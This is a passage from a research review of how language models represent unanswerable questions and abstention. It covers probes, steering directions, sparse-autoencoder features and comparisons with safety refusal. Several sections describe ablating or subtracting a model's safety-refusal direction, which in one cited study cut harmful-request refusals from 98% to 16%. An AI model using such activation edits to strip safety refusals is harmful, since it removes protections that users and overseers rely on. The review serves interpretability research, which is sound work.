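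The choice of layer explains some of this variation. When the team chose the common layer using four of the datasets, without MuSiQue and KUQ, transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. When they added those two datasets, the common layer changed in three models (from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5 9B, for instance), and the lowest score fell to 0.38.

Before the first transfer test, the team decided to count a model as having separate signals if its average transfer score was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below its average score within datasets. Four of the six models met this criterion, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the team chose each probe's layer using only its training dataset. But the criterion uses an average over every pair of datasets, so it cannot show which kinds of unanswerable question have separate signals.

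Another test gives some support to the idea that the signals have a common part. The team trained probes on two of the three kinds of question and tested them on the third. In Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC was 0.94 on passage questions, 0.81 on known unknowns and 0.78 on maths. In Ministral 3 8B, it was 0.87, 0.68 and 0.67. These figures are upper limits because they come from the layer that worked best on the test questions. They fit Lavi and colleagues' finding that directions learned from passage questions partly separate the two classes in SelfAware once the threshold is reset. Neither result contradicts the chance-level score in the last row of the table, which is for transfer in the other direction, from known unknowns to maths.

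### Different sources for answerable and unanswerable questions

The low score for transfer from SelfAware to SUM has a simpler explanation than a separate signal for known unknowns. A probe can score well on SelfAware just by recognising the trivia collections that supply its answerable questions. This doesn't help on SUM, where every question is a maths problem, so such a probe would fail there even if the model represented both grounds for unanswerability in the same way.

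KUQ has the same problem, because its two classes also come from different sources. A TF-IDF classifier does as well on it as on SelfAware, with an AUROC of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues trained this classifier on one set and tested it on the other, it still scored 0.89 to 0.91. Good transfer between SelfAware and KUQ therefore does not show that a language model has a general signal for known unknowns.

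The same problem affects other work on SelfAware. *Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, a 2026 forum post, reports a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but does not compare it with a classifier that uses only the words of the question. The probe could get much of that accuracy by telling trivia apart from other questions.

Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the influence of wording. They predicted each hidden state from the question's TF-IDF features and subtracted the prediction. For example, if questions containing "future" tend to have a higher value at one position in the hidden state, the subtraction removes that difference. New probes trained on what was left still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware, so the hidden states contain more than word frequencies. The effect on transfer differed between models.

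| Model | SelfAware → SUM, before | SelfAware → SUM, after | SelfAware ↔ KUQ, after | SelfAware → both maths sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

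In three models, transfer to SUM rose from near chance to almost 0.8. The original probes had probably relied on wording because it was the easiest cue. Without that cue, the new probes had to use something that also works on maths. In both Gemma models, the SelfAware probe now transferred better to maths than to the other set of known unknowns. Only Granite still showed the pattern that separate signals would produce, with good transfer between the two sets of known unknowns and almost none to maths.

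The subtraction is an imperfect control because it leaves in cues that depend on word order and may remove some of the real signal. A question about the future, for example, is often unanswerable because it is about the future.

### Angles between directions

Kamiński and colleagues also compared the difference-in-means directions themselves. The standard measure of how similar two directions u and v are is their cosine:

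cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In all six models, the direction for known unknowns lay further from the maths and passage directions than those two lay from each other. The difference was between 5 and 16 degrees.

However, the angle between two directions depends on the scale of the numbers in the hidden states. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. If the first number in the hidden states varies ten times as much across questions as the second, dividing it by 10 puts both on the same scale and turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Whitening rescales the whole hidden state in this way and also removes correlations between its numbers.

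After whitening, known unknowns were significantly closer in three models and not significantly further away in any. Replacing SQuAD 2.0 with MuSiQue also reversed the original result in both Gemma models, even without whitening.

The result for known unknowns also depends on the layer. A probe trained on KUQ scored 0.65 or less on SUM in five of the six models at one of the two common layers, but above 0.65 in three of the six at the other. Kamiński and colleagues therefore consider it unresolved whether known unknowns have a separate signal or share one with other unanswerable questions.

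### What minimal pairs can show

The maths and passage results are more trustworthy because the wording of these questions barely predicts whether they are answerable. TF-IDF did no better than chance on MuSiQue and scored only 0.24 on SUM. Both datasets consist of minimal pairs, which in SUM are a solvable problem and a version that a small edit makes unsolvable. The low SUM score is probably a side effect of this pairing, because a word-based classifier trained on one version tends to give the same label to the nearly identical version in the test set, where the correct label is the opposite. On all four maths and passage sets, the probes beat TF-IDF by at least 0.44.

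Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the good transfer within each of these two grounds. A difference in genre between answerable and unanswerable questions also cannot easily explain the poor transfer between maths and passages in some models. This poor transfer is better evidence against a single general signal than the failure of the SelfAware probe, though it holds only for particular models and layers.

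Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the field needs a set of known unknowns whose answerable and unanswerable questions match in wording. For example, one question could be how many people lived in Tokyo in 1950, and its match how many will live there in 2150. The year would still be a cue to which question is unanswerable, so the set would need several kinds of pair.

### Sparse features on five datasets

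A sparse autoencoder might offer a way around these problems, because it learns its features without labels and one of them might correspond to unanswerability in general. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for such a feature in Gemma 2, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features at each of two layers. They searched for the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 SQuAD examples. They then tested these features and an ordinary linear probe on four other datasets:

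- IDK, which has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage. Its unanswerable examples combine a question with the passage from a similar example.
- Equations, where the model has to compute n × t, for instance, but the prompt gives values only for n and u.
- Celebrities, where a short text mentions a person and the question asks for that person's age. The answerable version names the actor Gerard Butler and the unanswerable one names Tania Scott.

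On SQuAD itself, the best single feature was right about 80% of the time at the later layer, and the linear probe about 90%. On the other datasets, both gave inconsistent results. Several features and the probe did well on equations at the later layer but much worse at the earlier one. Some features worked on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the features did badly on BoolQ. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made performance on the other datasets considerably worse.

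The earlier layer contained good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD did not select them. Combining several SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can miss features that generalise. They suspect that autoencoders split a complex concept such as answerability into several narrower features. If so, finding a different feature for each dataset does not show that the model itself has a different signal for each.

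The celebrity set also defines answerability differently. Neither version of the text gives the person's age, so a detector that had learned from SQuAD to check whether the passage contains the answer should call both unanswerable. The dataset would count half of those calls as errors. Poor transfer to that set therefore doesn't necessarily mean the detector is faulty. It may only reflect the difference between a passage that lacks the answer and a model that doesn't know it.

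### Steering across reasons to abstain

Transfer tests show whether two kinds of question look alike in the hidden states, but not whether the model uses the same information to abstain on both. In November 2026, Itai and colleagues used steering to investigate this. They built matched pairs for three reasons to abstain: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. The pairs for ambiguity and missing knowledge include the questions about *Casino Royale* and the invented novel "Starlight Reverie". One harm pair matches a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan. The harm pairs help test whether safety refusal shares anything with the other two.

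The team computed one direction for each reason from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding a direction generally increased abstention for the reason it came from and subtracting it decreased abstention. The effects also crossed between reasons:

| Direction used for steering | Other kinds of abstention affected |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Missing knowledge |
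| Missing knowledge | Ambiguity, harm |
| Harm | Ambiguity, missing knowledge |

In one example, the researchers asked a model who plays Susie Trenton, a nonexistent character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unsteered model reasoned that it could not recall her. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harm, the model answered that Emily Lacey, a nonexistent actress, played the part. A change meant to make a model less cautious about harmless requests could therefore also make it invent facts. Itai and colleagues also warn of the opposite risk, that reducing unnecessary abstention could weaken safety refusals.

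The researchers attribute the cross-effects to a component the directions share. At the most effective layers, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These values are small, but random directions in hidden states of this size usually have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. At the steering strength of 16 that the researchers used, a cosine of 0.19 means that a push along one direction also pushes 16 × 0.19, or about 3, along the other. This could be enough to change behaviour, since they saw noticeable effects even at low strengths.

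However, the common component cannot explain why the direction for harm affected abstention on ambiguous questions but the direction for ambiguity did not affect safety refusals. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it does not account for this difference. One reason for the difference may be that Qwen3-4B refused every harmful request before steering, and weak steering may not be enough to overcome such a strong tendency.

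The direction for ambiguity also shows that a direction can influence behaviour without separating the questions well. Itai and colleagues divided the distance between the two class averages by the spread within the classes. This ratio reached 2.65 for harm and 1.15 for missing knowledge, but did not rise noticeably for ambiguity in the middle layers, where steering worked.

These results come from two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the test pairs were built the same way as the pairs used to compute the directions. Another language model, Kimi K3, both wrote and checked the pairs.

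### Missing knowledge and safety refusal

Three other studies from 2026 compare safety refusal with other reasons to decline, and their results look contradictory at first.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four similar questions. One set asks for the phone number of:

- Zane Carter, a character in a novel, which the model cannot know;
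- Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building, which would invade her privacy;
- the Library of Congress, which is the answerable counterpart of the first question;
- the building's management office, which is the harmless counterpart of the second.

Subtracting the average hidden state for the third kind of question from the average for the first gives a direction for missing knowledge. The second and fourth kinds give a direction for safety in the same way. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Three were ordinary chat models, and three were versions with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

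Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a remainder. The common part is the direction halfway between the two, and each direction's projection on it was 0.92 to 0.95. These projections follow from the cosine between the two directions, so they add no further evidence of overlap. If the cosine is c, the projection is √((1 + c)/2), which gives 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70. Even two directions at right angles would have a projection of 0.71.

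Probes transferred much better from safety questions to knowledge questions than the reverse. A probe trained on safety questions classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions correctly, but one trained on knowledge questions classified only 58% to 63% of the safety questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusal depends more on the common part. They propose that the decision to decline forms first and the reason is determined in the model's last layers. In those layers, the common direction favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

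However, the knowledge questions usually differ from their counterparts in having an invented name. A probe may rely on this cue, which the safety questions lack. The researchers also kept each probe's original threshold, so a shift in scores between the two kinds of question could account for part of the gap.

Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, reached the opposite conclusion about overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for safety refusal and for abstention due to missing knowledge had an average cosine of 0.05 across layers and a maximum of 0.18. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16% but did not significantly change abstention due to missing knowledge, which went from 82% to 88%.

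*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 reasons to decline, including incomplete questions, questions with no determinate answer, requests beyond the model's abilities and several kinds of harm. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to zero. The directions for harm were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete questions or requests beyond the model's abilities.

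Cosines of about 0.5 can come from a shared comparison group even if these reasons have no signal in common. For ten of the 11 directions, the researchers subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two kinds of question and the average for the harmless pool are all equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are the sides that meet at the harmless average, so they are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5.

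Joad and colleagues also report that steering along any of the directions has nearly the same effect. At the strengths they used, most directions made the models refuse over 90% of all requests, harmful or not. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen 7B, which left the refusal rate at about half, as before. The wording of refusals varied between directions, from brief expressions of confusion to warnings about the law. But when a model refuses almost everything, its refusal rate can't show whether the directions differ.

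| Study | Reasons compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge and safety | 0.70–0.79 |
| Joad and colleagues | 11 reasons, in pairs | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge and harm | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity and harm | 0.09 |
| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge and safety | 0.05 on average |

The results of Son and colleagues directly conflict with Aaliyan's. In Gemma 2 9B, Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.71, while Aaliyan found 0.12. Son and colleagues report the layer with the highest cosine, and Aaliyan reports the layer where the safety direction was strongest. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Aaliyan's highest value at any layer of Llama 3.1 8B was far below the 0.79 that Son and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, a closely related model.

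The prompts are a more likely cause. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six models declined the first two questions and answered the other two. Each direction therefore runs from questions the models answer to questions they decline, so it will include the decision to decline, whatever the reason. Their knowledge questions also deal with sensitive topics such as personal data, forged documents and access to accounts, so the models may have declined some partly for safety reasons. Itai and colleagues did not select questions by the model's behaviour, and took their knowledge questions from ordinary Google searches. Prompt structure alone can change a cosine considerably. Du and Hu found an average cosine of 0.24 between directions for impossible questions and safety refusal, which fell to 0.09 after they removed what answerable prompts have in common.

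Removing a direction and subtracting it are also different interventions. Aaliyan removed the safety direction, setting the hidden state's component along it to zero. Itai and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of the harm direction, which can push that component well below zero. Abstention due to missing knowledge could therefore survive removal but weaken under subtraction.

When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests. On a different set of harmful prompts, removing the direction for any single category from Gemma 2 9B stopped at most 14% of refusals, while removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. The mixture result is better evidence of a common component than the cosines, but the component may represent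 the act of declining rather than the recognition that a question has no answer.

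## Why does a model answer when its hidden states mark the question as unanswerable?

A model may make up a value for an impossible expression because it has no internal sign that the expression is impossible, or because it has the sign but the sign doesn't change its reply. Du and Hu favour the second explanation and call it a routing failure, meaning that the information is in the hidden states but doesn't reach whatever produces abstention. Sceptics reply that probes make a model seem to recognise more than it does, because researchers train a probe on many labelled examples and then compare it with a model that saw none of them and was given only a plain prompt.

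### Impossible maths and code

Du and Hu built two datasets of matched pairs. One has 800 pairs of maths questions in 16 categories, including division by zero and inverting singular matrices, which have no inverse. The other has 800 pairs of Python expressions. In each Python pair, one expression returns a value and the other raises an error or never finishes. The length of a prompt does not predict whether the task is impossible.

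They tested 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they used half of the prompts to build a direction and the other half to test it:

1. Record the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer.
2. Find the 100 directions along which the hidden states of answerable prompts vary most.
3. Remove these 100 components from every hidden state, leaving a remainder r.
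4. Compute d = mean(r for impossible) − mean(r for answerable), and scale d to length 1.
5. Score a new prompt by the cosine between its remainder and d.

This step is meant to remove what answerable prompts share, such as topic and format. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. The first ranges from −10 to 10 depending on the topic, and the second is 1 for impossible prompts and 0 for answerable ones. Removing the first number would leave only the one that distinguishes impossible prompts from answerable ones.

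Removing 100 components from the hidden states raised the average AUROC across the 22 combinations of model and dataset from 0.907 to 0.939 (range 0.841 to 0.993 after removal), so the removal makes the signal easier to read along a single direction. The removed components also carry much of the information about answerability, since they gave an AUROC of 0.890 on their own. In three of four comparisons, an ordinary linear classifier trained on the full hidden states did at least as well as one trained on what remained after the removal.

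Detection was much better for some kinds of impossibility than for others. Du and Hu give these figures for eight models from an earlier round of tests:

| Category | AUROC, range across eight models |
|---|---|
| Sum of a divergent series | 1.00 |
| Square root of a negative number | 1.00 |
| Division by zero | 0.97–1.00 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | 0.67–0.87 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | 0.55–0.96 |

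Part of the signal may come from marks visible in the prompt, such as a zero divisor or a minus sign under a root. By contrast, a model has to calculate to find out that a matrix is singular. Du and Hu show that the direction doesn't simply track difficulty, since it separates hard from easy solvable prompts with an AUROC of only 0.61. But none of the five alternative explanations they test involves a classifier given only the words and symbols of the prompt.

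The leading example, cot(−540°), is an undefined trigonometric value, one of the categories in which the signal is weakest. When a model answers 0, its hidden states may not have clearly marked the question as unanswerable.

### Steering impossible and solvable prompts

Du and Hu tested whether the direction affects replies by steering four models with it and with random directions of the same size. They added the direction on solvable prompts to see whether the model would call them invalid. They subtracted it on impossible prompts that the model had already flagged, for instance by writing that the value is undefined, to see whether the model would answer instead. The table shows the increase in the share of replies that changed, compared with a random direction, in percentage points. Each figure is for the most effective of four steering strengths.

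| Model | Solvable maths called invalid | Impossible maths no longer flagged | Solvable code called invalid | Impossible code no longer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

All 16 effects are positive, so steering along the direction does more than an arbitrary push of the same size. But the samples are small. Gemma's 40-point effect on impossible code is a net change in 6 of 15 replies. Picking the best of four strengths also favours the direction. Strong steering often produced broken text, which Du and Hu counted as unchanged replies. At the highest strength, this happened in 98% of Qwen3-14B's replies to impossible maths prompts.

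The labels are another weak point. A language model helped decide whether each reply flagged the problem, and the first author reviewed only uncertain cases. A second pass overturned 10 of the 37 apparent changes in Mistral's code replies, though the main effect for that model stayed at 35 points. The Qwen3-8B figures use uncorrected first-pass labels. An earlier analysis, which searched for keywords, produced larger effects in 17 of the 24 comparisons Du and Hu made across maths, code and passage questions.

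The table also leaves out impossible questions that the model answers, which matter most for the routing account. If the signal is there but too weak to affect the reply, strengthening it should make the model flag these questions. A broader and cruder test of 16 models comes closest to checking this. Steering reduced the share of impossible prompts that received made-up answers by an average of 13 percentage points in maths and 9 in code, but only 0.4 for passage questions. Strengthening the signal therefore prevented only a small part of the made-up answers.

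### What a low cosine with safety refusal can explain

Du and Hu propose that the signal has little effect because the mechanism that models use to refuse harmful requests does not use it. They computed a safety direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.087 and never exceeded 0.130. The two directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, although these cosines are 2 to 13 times what random directions produce.

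They also computed a direction from the models' behaviour, by taking the average hidden state for impossible prompts that a model flagged and subtracting the average for those it answered. Over six combinations of model and dataset, this direction had a mean cosine similarity of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety direction.

These results rule out one route from recognition to abstention, but they don't explain why models often answer anyway. In the eight combinations for which Du and Hu report counts, the models flagged 184 of 386 impossible prompts. Some mechanism that has little to do with safety refusal therefore produces a suitable reply about half of the time. The angle between two fixed directions also cannot explain why a model flags one impossible question and answers the next, because that angle is the same for every prompt.

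Safety refusal is also not the obvious way to handle these questions. The right reply to "84 ÷ 0" is that the value is undefined, and none of the 50 impossible prompts drew a plain "I cannot answer" in any combination.

The cosine of 0.40 is more informative. If flagged and unflagged prompts differed only in how strongly the model represents impossibility, the two directions should be nearly the same. The lower value suggests that something else also affects the reply. But each behavioural direction comes from at most 50 prompts, and sampling error tends to pull a cosine towards zero, so the true alignment may well be higher than the average. For Mistral on maths, the 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.52.

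The safety direction can carry information about impossibility even if its cosine with the impossibility direction is low. Used alone, it separated impossible from solvable maths prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.834. Suppose the average impossible prompt lies 10 units further along the impossibility direction than the average solvable one. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to it, the difference is 1 unit, which is enough to separate the classes if prompts within each class vary by only half a unit along it. Du and Hu attribute the overlap to topic and format, which both directions partly reflect.

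They then compared six chat models with their base versions, the models before instruction training, to test whether training had made the two directions less similar. The base models already separated impossible from solvable maths with a mean AUROC of 0.977. Their cosine with the safety direction was also low, and it rose by only 0.037 on average in the chat versions. Instruction training thus neither created the signal nor connected it to safety refusal. We would also expect a low cosine if harm and impossibility were simply unrelated subjects.

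The direction is less reliable for questions that are unanswerable for other reasons. When built from maths prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.98 on school problems with missing information and 0.59 to 0.90 on questions with false premises, depending on the model. On questions about a passage, steering raised the share of answerable questions that models treated as unanswerable by 4 to 24 percentage points. Du and Hu could not measure whether steering the other way made models treat unanswerable passage questions as answerable, because the four models together had flagged only seven of them without steering. For this reason, they limit their conclusion to formal impossibility.

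### Abstention that does not follow answerability

The forum post on Llama 3.1 8B appears to show a wider gap between recognition and behaviour. Its SelfAware probe had a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, while the model abstained on 252 of the 1,032 unanswerable questions (24.4%). But the model abstained slightly more often on the answerable questions, at 641 of 2,337 (27.4%).

Many of those are trivia questions, and the model may have declined the ones whose answers it could not recall, which is a different reason for abstaining from the one the probe detects. The counting method may also have lowered the abstention rate for unanswerable questions. A small language model sorted the replies into answers and abstentions, and only 15 of its verdicts were checked. It could have counted a reply that set out several views on an unsettled question as an answer, even though that is a good way to respond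 to such a question.

The post also reports that the unanswerable questions the model answered lay further from the answerable ones than those on which it abstained. Their average score was −1.82, compared with −1.47 for the abstentions and about +1.5 for answerable questions. If the model answered because its signal was weak, the questions it answered should have been closer to the answerable ones. The result therefore counts against weak recognition as the cause, but only if the direction measures answerability. In SelfAware, a very low score may just mean that a question reads nothing like trivia.

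### Refusal wording in small models

Kazei looked for the decision to abstain by comparing factual questions that small models declined with those they answered wrongly. A probe on the hidden states was more accurate than the best classifier using only information about the prompt, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. The margin in Llama 3.2 3B was 2.2 points, within the noise, although a similar probe gained 18 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

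The Qwen probe was detecting the opening words that the model was about to produce. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into next-token predictions, the top ten tokens were all forms of "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As of" followed by the date its training data ends.

Adding the direction at the last layer made the model begin 97% of its replies to 30 wrongly answered questions with refusal wording, but only 30% of the replies were refusals. In most of the others, the model wrote the opening words and then answered the question. Starting the reply with those words, without changing any hidden state, led to a refusal about equally often. Strongly subtracting the direction turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers, but 93% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins and has little effect on the facts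 available to the model.

Kazei then searched a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. One feature promotes opening with "as" and was active on every question the model declined and on 49% of those it answered wrongly. Adding this feature's direction made a refusal opening the most likely first token for all 30 wrongly answered questions. Other features linked to refusals respond to apologies, official language or polite phrasing.

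The same search found no comparable feature for confabulation, or confidently inventing an answer. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing and format. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default, whether or not it has the fact, and abstains when a cue such as a recent date triggers the refusal wording. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, abstention is the default and familiar names suppress it.

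If that is right, the model gives some wrong answers because it has no signal of ignorance to route, rather than because routing fails. However, the search covered only one autoencoder, trained on the last layer of the base version of the model, and its features accounted for only half of the variation in the hidden states. A marker of confabulation could exist in an earlier layer or in the variation that the autoencoder misses.

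A model could also contain a fairly accurate signal of its errors but base abstention on a less accurate one. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens, once calibrated, tracked correctness. In Gemma models, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often they abstained.

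### Do hidden states contain more than the output?

All these explanations assume that the hidden states contain a judgement missing from the model's output. The best-known case for this assumption is *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), in which Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on the tokens that make up the exact answer. They found that a model sometimes encodes the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

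*Revealing economic facts* (2025) adds evidence from a different task, estimating economic statistics. A linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples was often more accurate than the language model's written estimate, especially for less common statistics. The advantage held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. A linear model trained only on other statistics also gave better estimates, so the advantage does not come only from having seen labels for the statistic being estimated.

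Labels explain much more of the gap in another case. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect options across 50 labeled questions. They then used this average difference as a direction for choosing answers to new questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid confident falsehoods, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% when they chose answers using the model's own probabilities and 80% when they used the direction.

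However, the direction was built from 50 TruthfulQA questions with their answers, while the model's probabilities were computed without such examples. In three smaller models, a direction built from science questions improved TruthfulQA results by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 38 to 45 for one built from TruthfulQA itself. Most of the improvement therefore depended on examples from the same test.

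The science direction also failed to improve answers that a model wrote itself. Using it to choose among five replies to each trivia question gave a correct answer 35.3% of the time, while the model's single most likely reply was correct 36.0% of the time. Choosing a correct reply whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in format between short options and full replies. They suggest building the direction from examples in the same format as the replies, but did not test this.

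### A judgement hidden by a threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that a model can appear unable to judge an argument even though its output contains most of the judgement. They gave models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, replied YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

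Before a model picks a word, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Villuri and colleagues subtracted one score from the other:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the model has to choose between the two words, it outputs YES whenever this margin m is above 0. If two valid conclusions have margins of 9 and 8, and two invalid ones have margins of 6 and 5, the model outputs YES for all four, although a threshold of 7 would separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones.

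Qwen3-0.6B was close to this case. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe, but the margins lay 4.6 standard deviations above 0, so the model never output NO. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 82%. The examples centred the margins on 0 and left their order largely unchanged.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
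| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| AUROC of the YES–NO margin | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of the model's replies | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81% | 94% |

In the larger model, the probe adds almost nothing to the margin. The model's replies were less accurate mainly because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO.

From this, Villuri and colleagues derive a test for any model whose replies look uninformative:

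- If the margin ranks the cases well, the threshold is in the wrong place, and a better prompt or a correction to the output should help.
- If only the probe ranks them well, the output misses information that the hidden states contain.
- If neither does, there is no sign that the model has made the judgement at all.

In a second task, where models had to check where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid, the probe found some information missing from the output. On short paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output margin. On long paths, both were near chance. The threshold therefore accounts for most of the gap in the logic task but not in every task.

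These experiments did not use unanswerable questions, but the pattern may well extend to them. Slobodkin and colleagues' hint that a question might be unanswerable changed the models' replies far more than it changed the accuracy of the probes, much as the worked examples changed the threshold but mostly kept the order of the margins. Training that rewards guesses over "I don't know" could similarly shift the threshold towards answering. A model would then represent "84 ÷ 0" as less likely to have a value than "84 ÷ 2", and still start its reply with a number in both cases. This would be a simpler explanation than a missing connection to safety refusal.

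The explanation won't cover every model. When Chen and colleagues asked a small model whether passages were sufficient, its judgement ranked pairs barely better than chance, and far worse than a direction in its hidden states did. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because it doesn't change how the pairs are ranked.

### What a fair comparison requires

The difference in accuracy between a probe and a model doesn't show how often the model "knows" better than it answers, because the two may be wrong on different questions. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about such gaps, considers a model that is right about 70% of the time and a probe that is right about 75%. Out of 100 questions, both could be right on 60, the probe alone on 15, and the model alone on 10. Researchers have to examine the 25 questions where only one is right to find out what the probe has picked up.

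Classifiers that use the model's output should also be trained on the same labelled examples as the probe. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted how sensitive a model would be to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, and beat a word-based classifier by 0.11 in AUROC. It beat a second classifier, trained on the entropy of the model's output (a measure of how spread out its predictions are), by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141), so the two were statistically indistinguishable. The paper recommends making this kind of comparison on the same problems by default.

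A stricter test combines everything visible in the prompt and output and then measures what the hidden states add. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain as

gain = AUROC(visible signals + hidden states) − AUROC(visible signals)

One study tested whether hidden states improve error detection beyond visible signals, which include the text of the question and answer, the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the agreement among repeated answers. It used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the models had to name the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and the detector had to spot invented numbers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, since the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen.

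On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues included the full text of its reply among the visible signals. Hidden states thus added information, but much less than a probe's score alone would suggest. Li and colleagues also note that Orgad and colleagues' probes generalised to new datasets only slightly better than a baseline that used the output's logits.

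The share of the probe signal that output confidence doesn't explain varies by model. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that output confidence accounted for 60.3% of the signal on average across 14 models, and that classifiers using only the output could not recover the rest. What hidden states add also depends on whether the answers being compared are to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states recorded early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions of which answers were correct across different questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty. They could still be used to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is the same for both.

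The fairest baseline for a probe that detects unanswerable questions would be the same model, given a few worked examples and asked whether the question has an answer. Researchers would measure the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", rather than just reading its final answer, and set the threshold on the same labelled questions that they used to train the probe. They would then test both methods on matched pairs from another dataset, along with a classifier given only the words.

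Du and Hu ran a more limited comparison on 100 maths prompts with a Llama model. Semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers per prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.625, while a measure based on hidden states reached 0.841. This favours hidden states, but semantic entropy is a weak baseline here because it misses errors that a model repeats every time. Labels were also essential, since the best of four methods that searched for the impossibility direction without them reached an AUROC of only 0.675.

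A probe can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the model's output, because it classifies the question before the model writes anything. Semantic entropy requires several complete answers, and asking the model whether the question is answerable requires an extra run.

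## How well does a probe work as a trigger for abstention?

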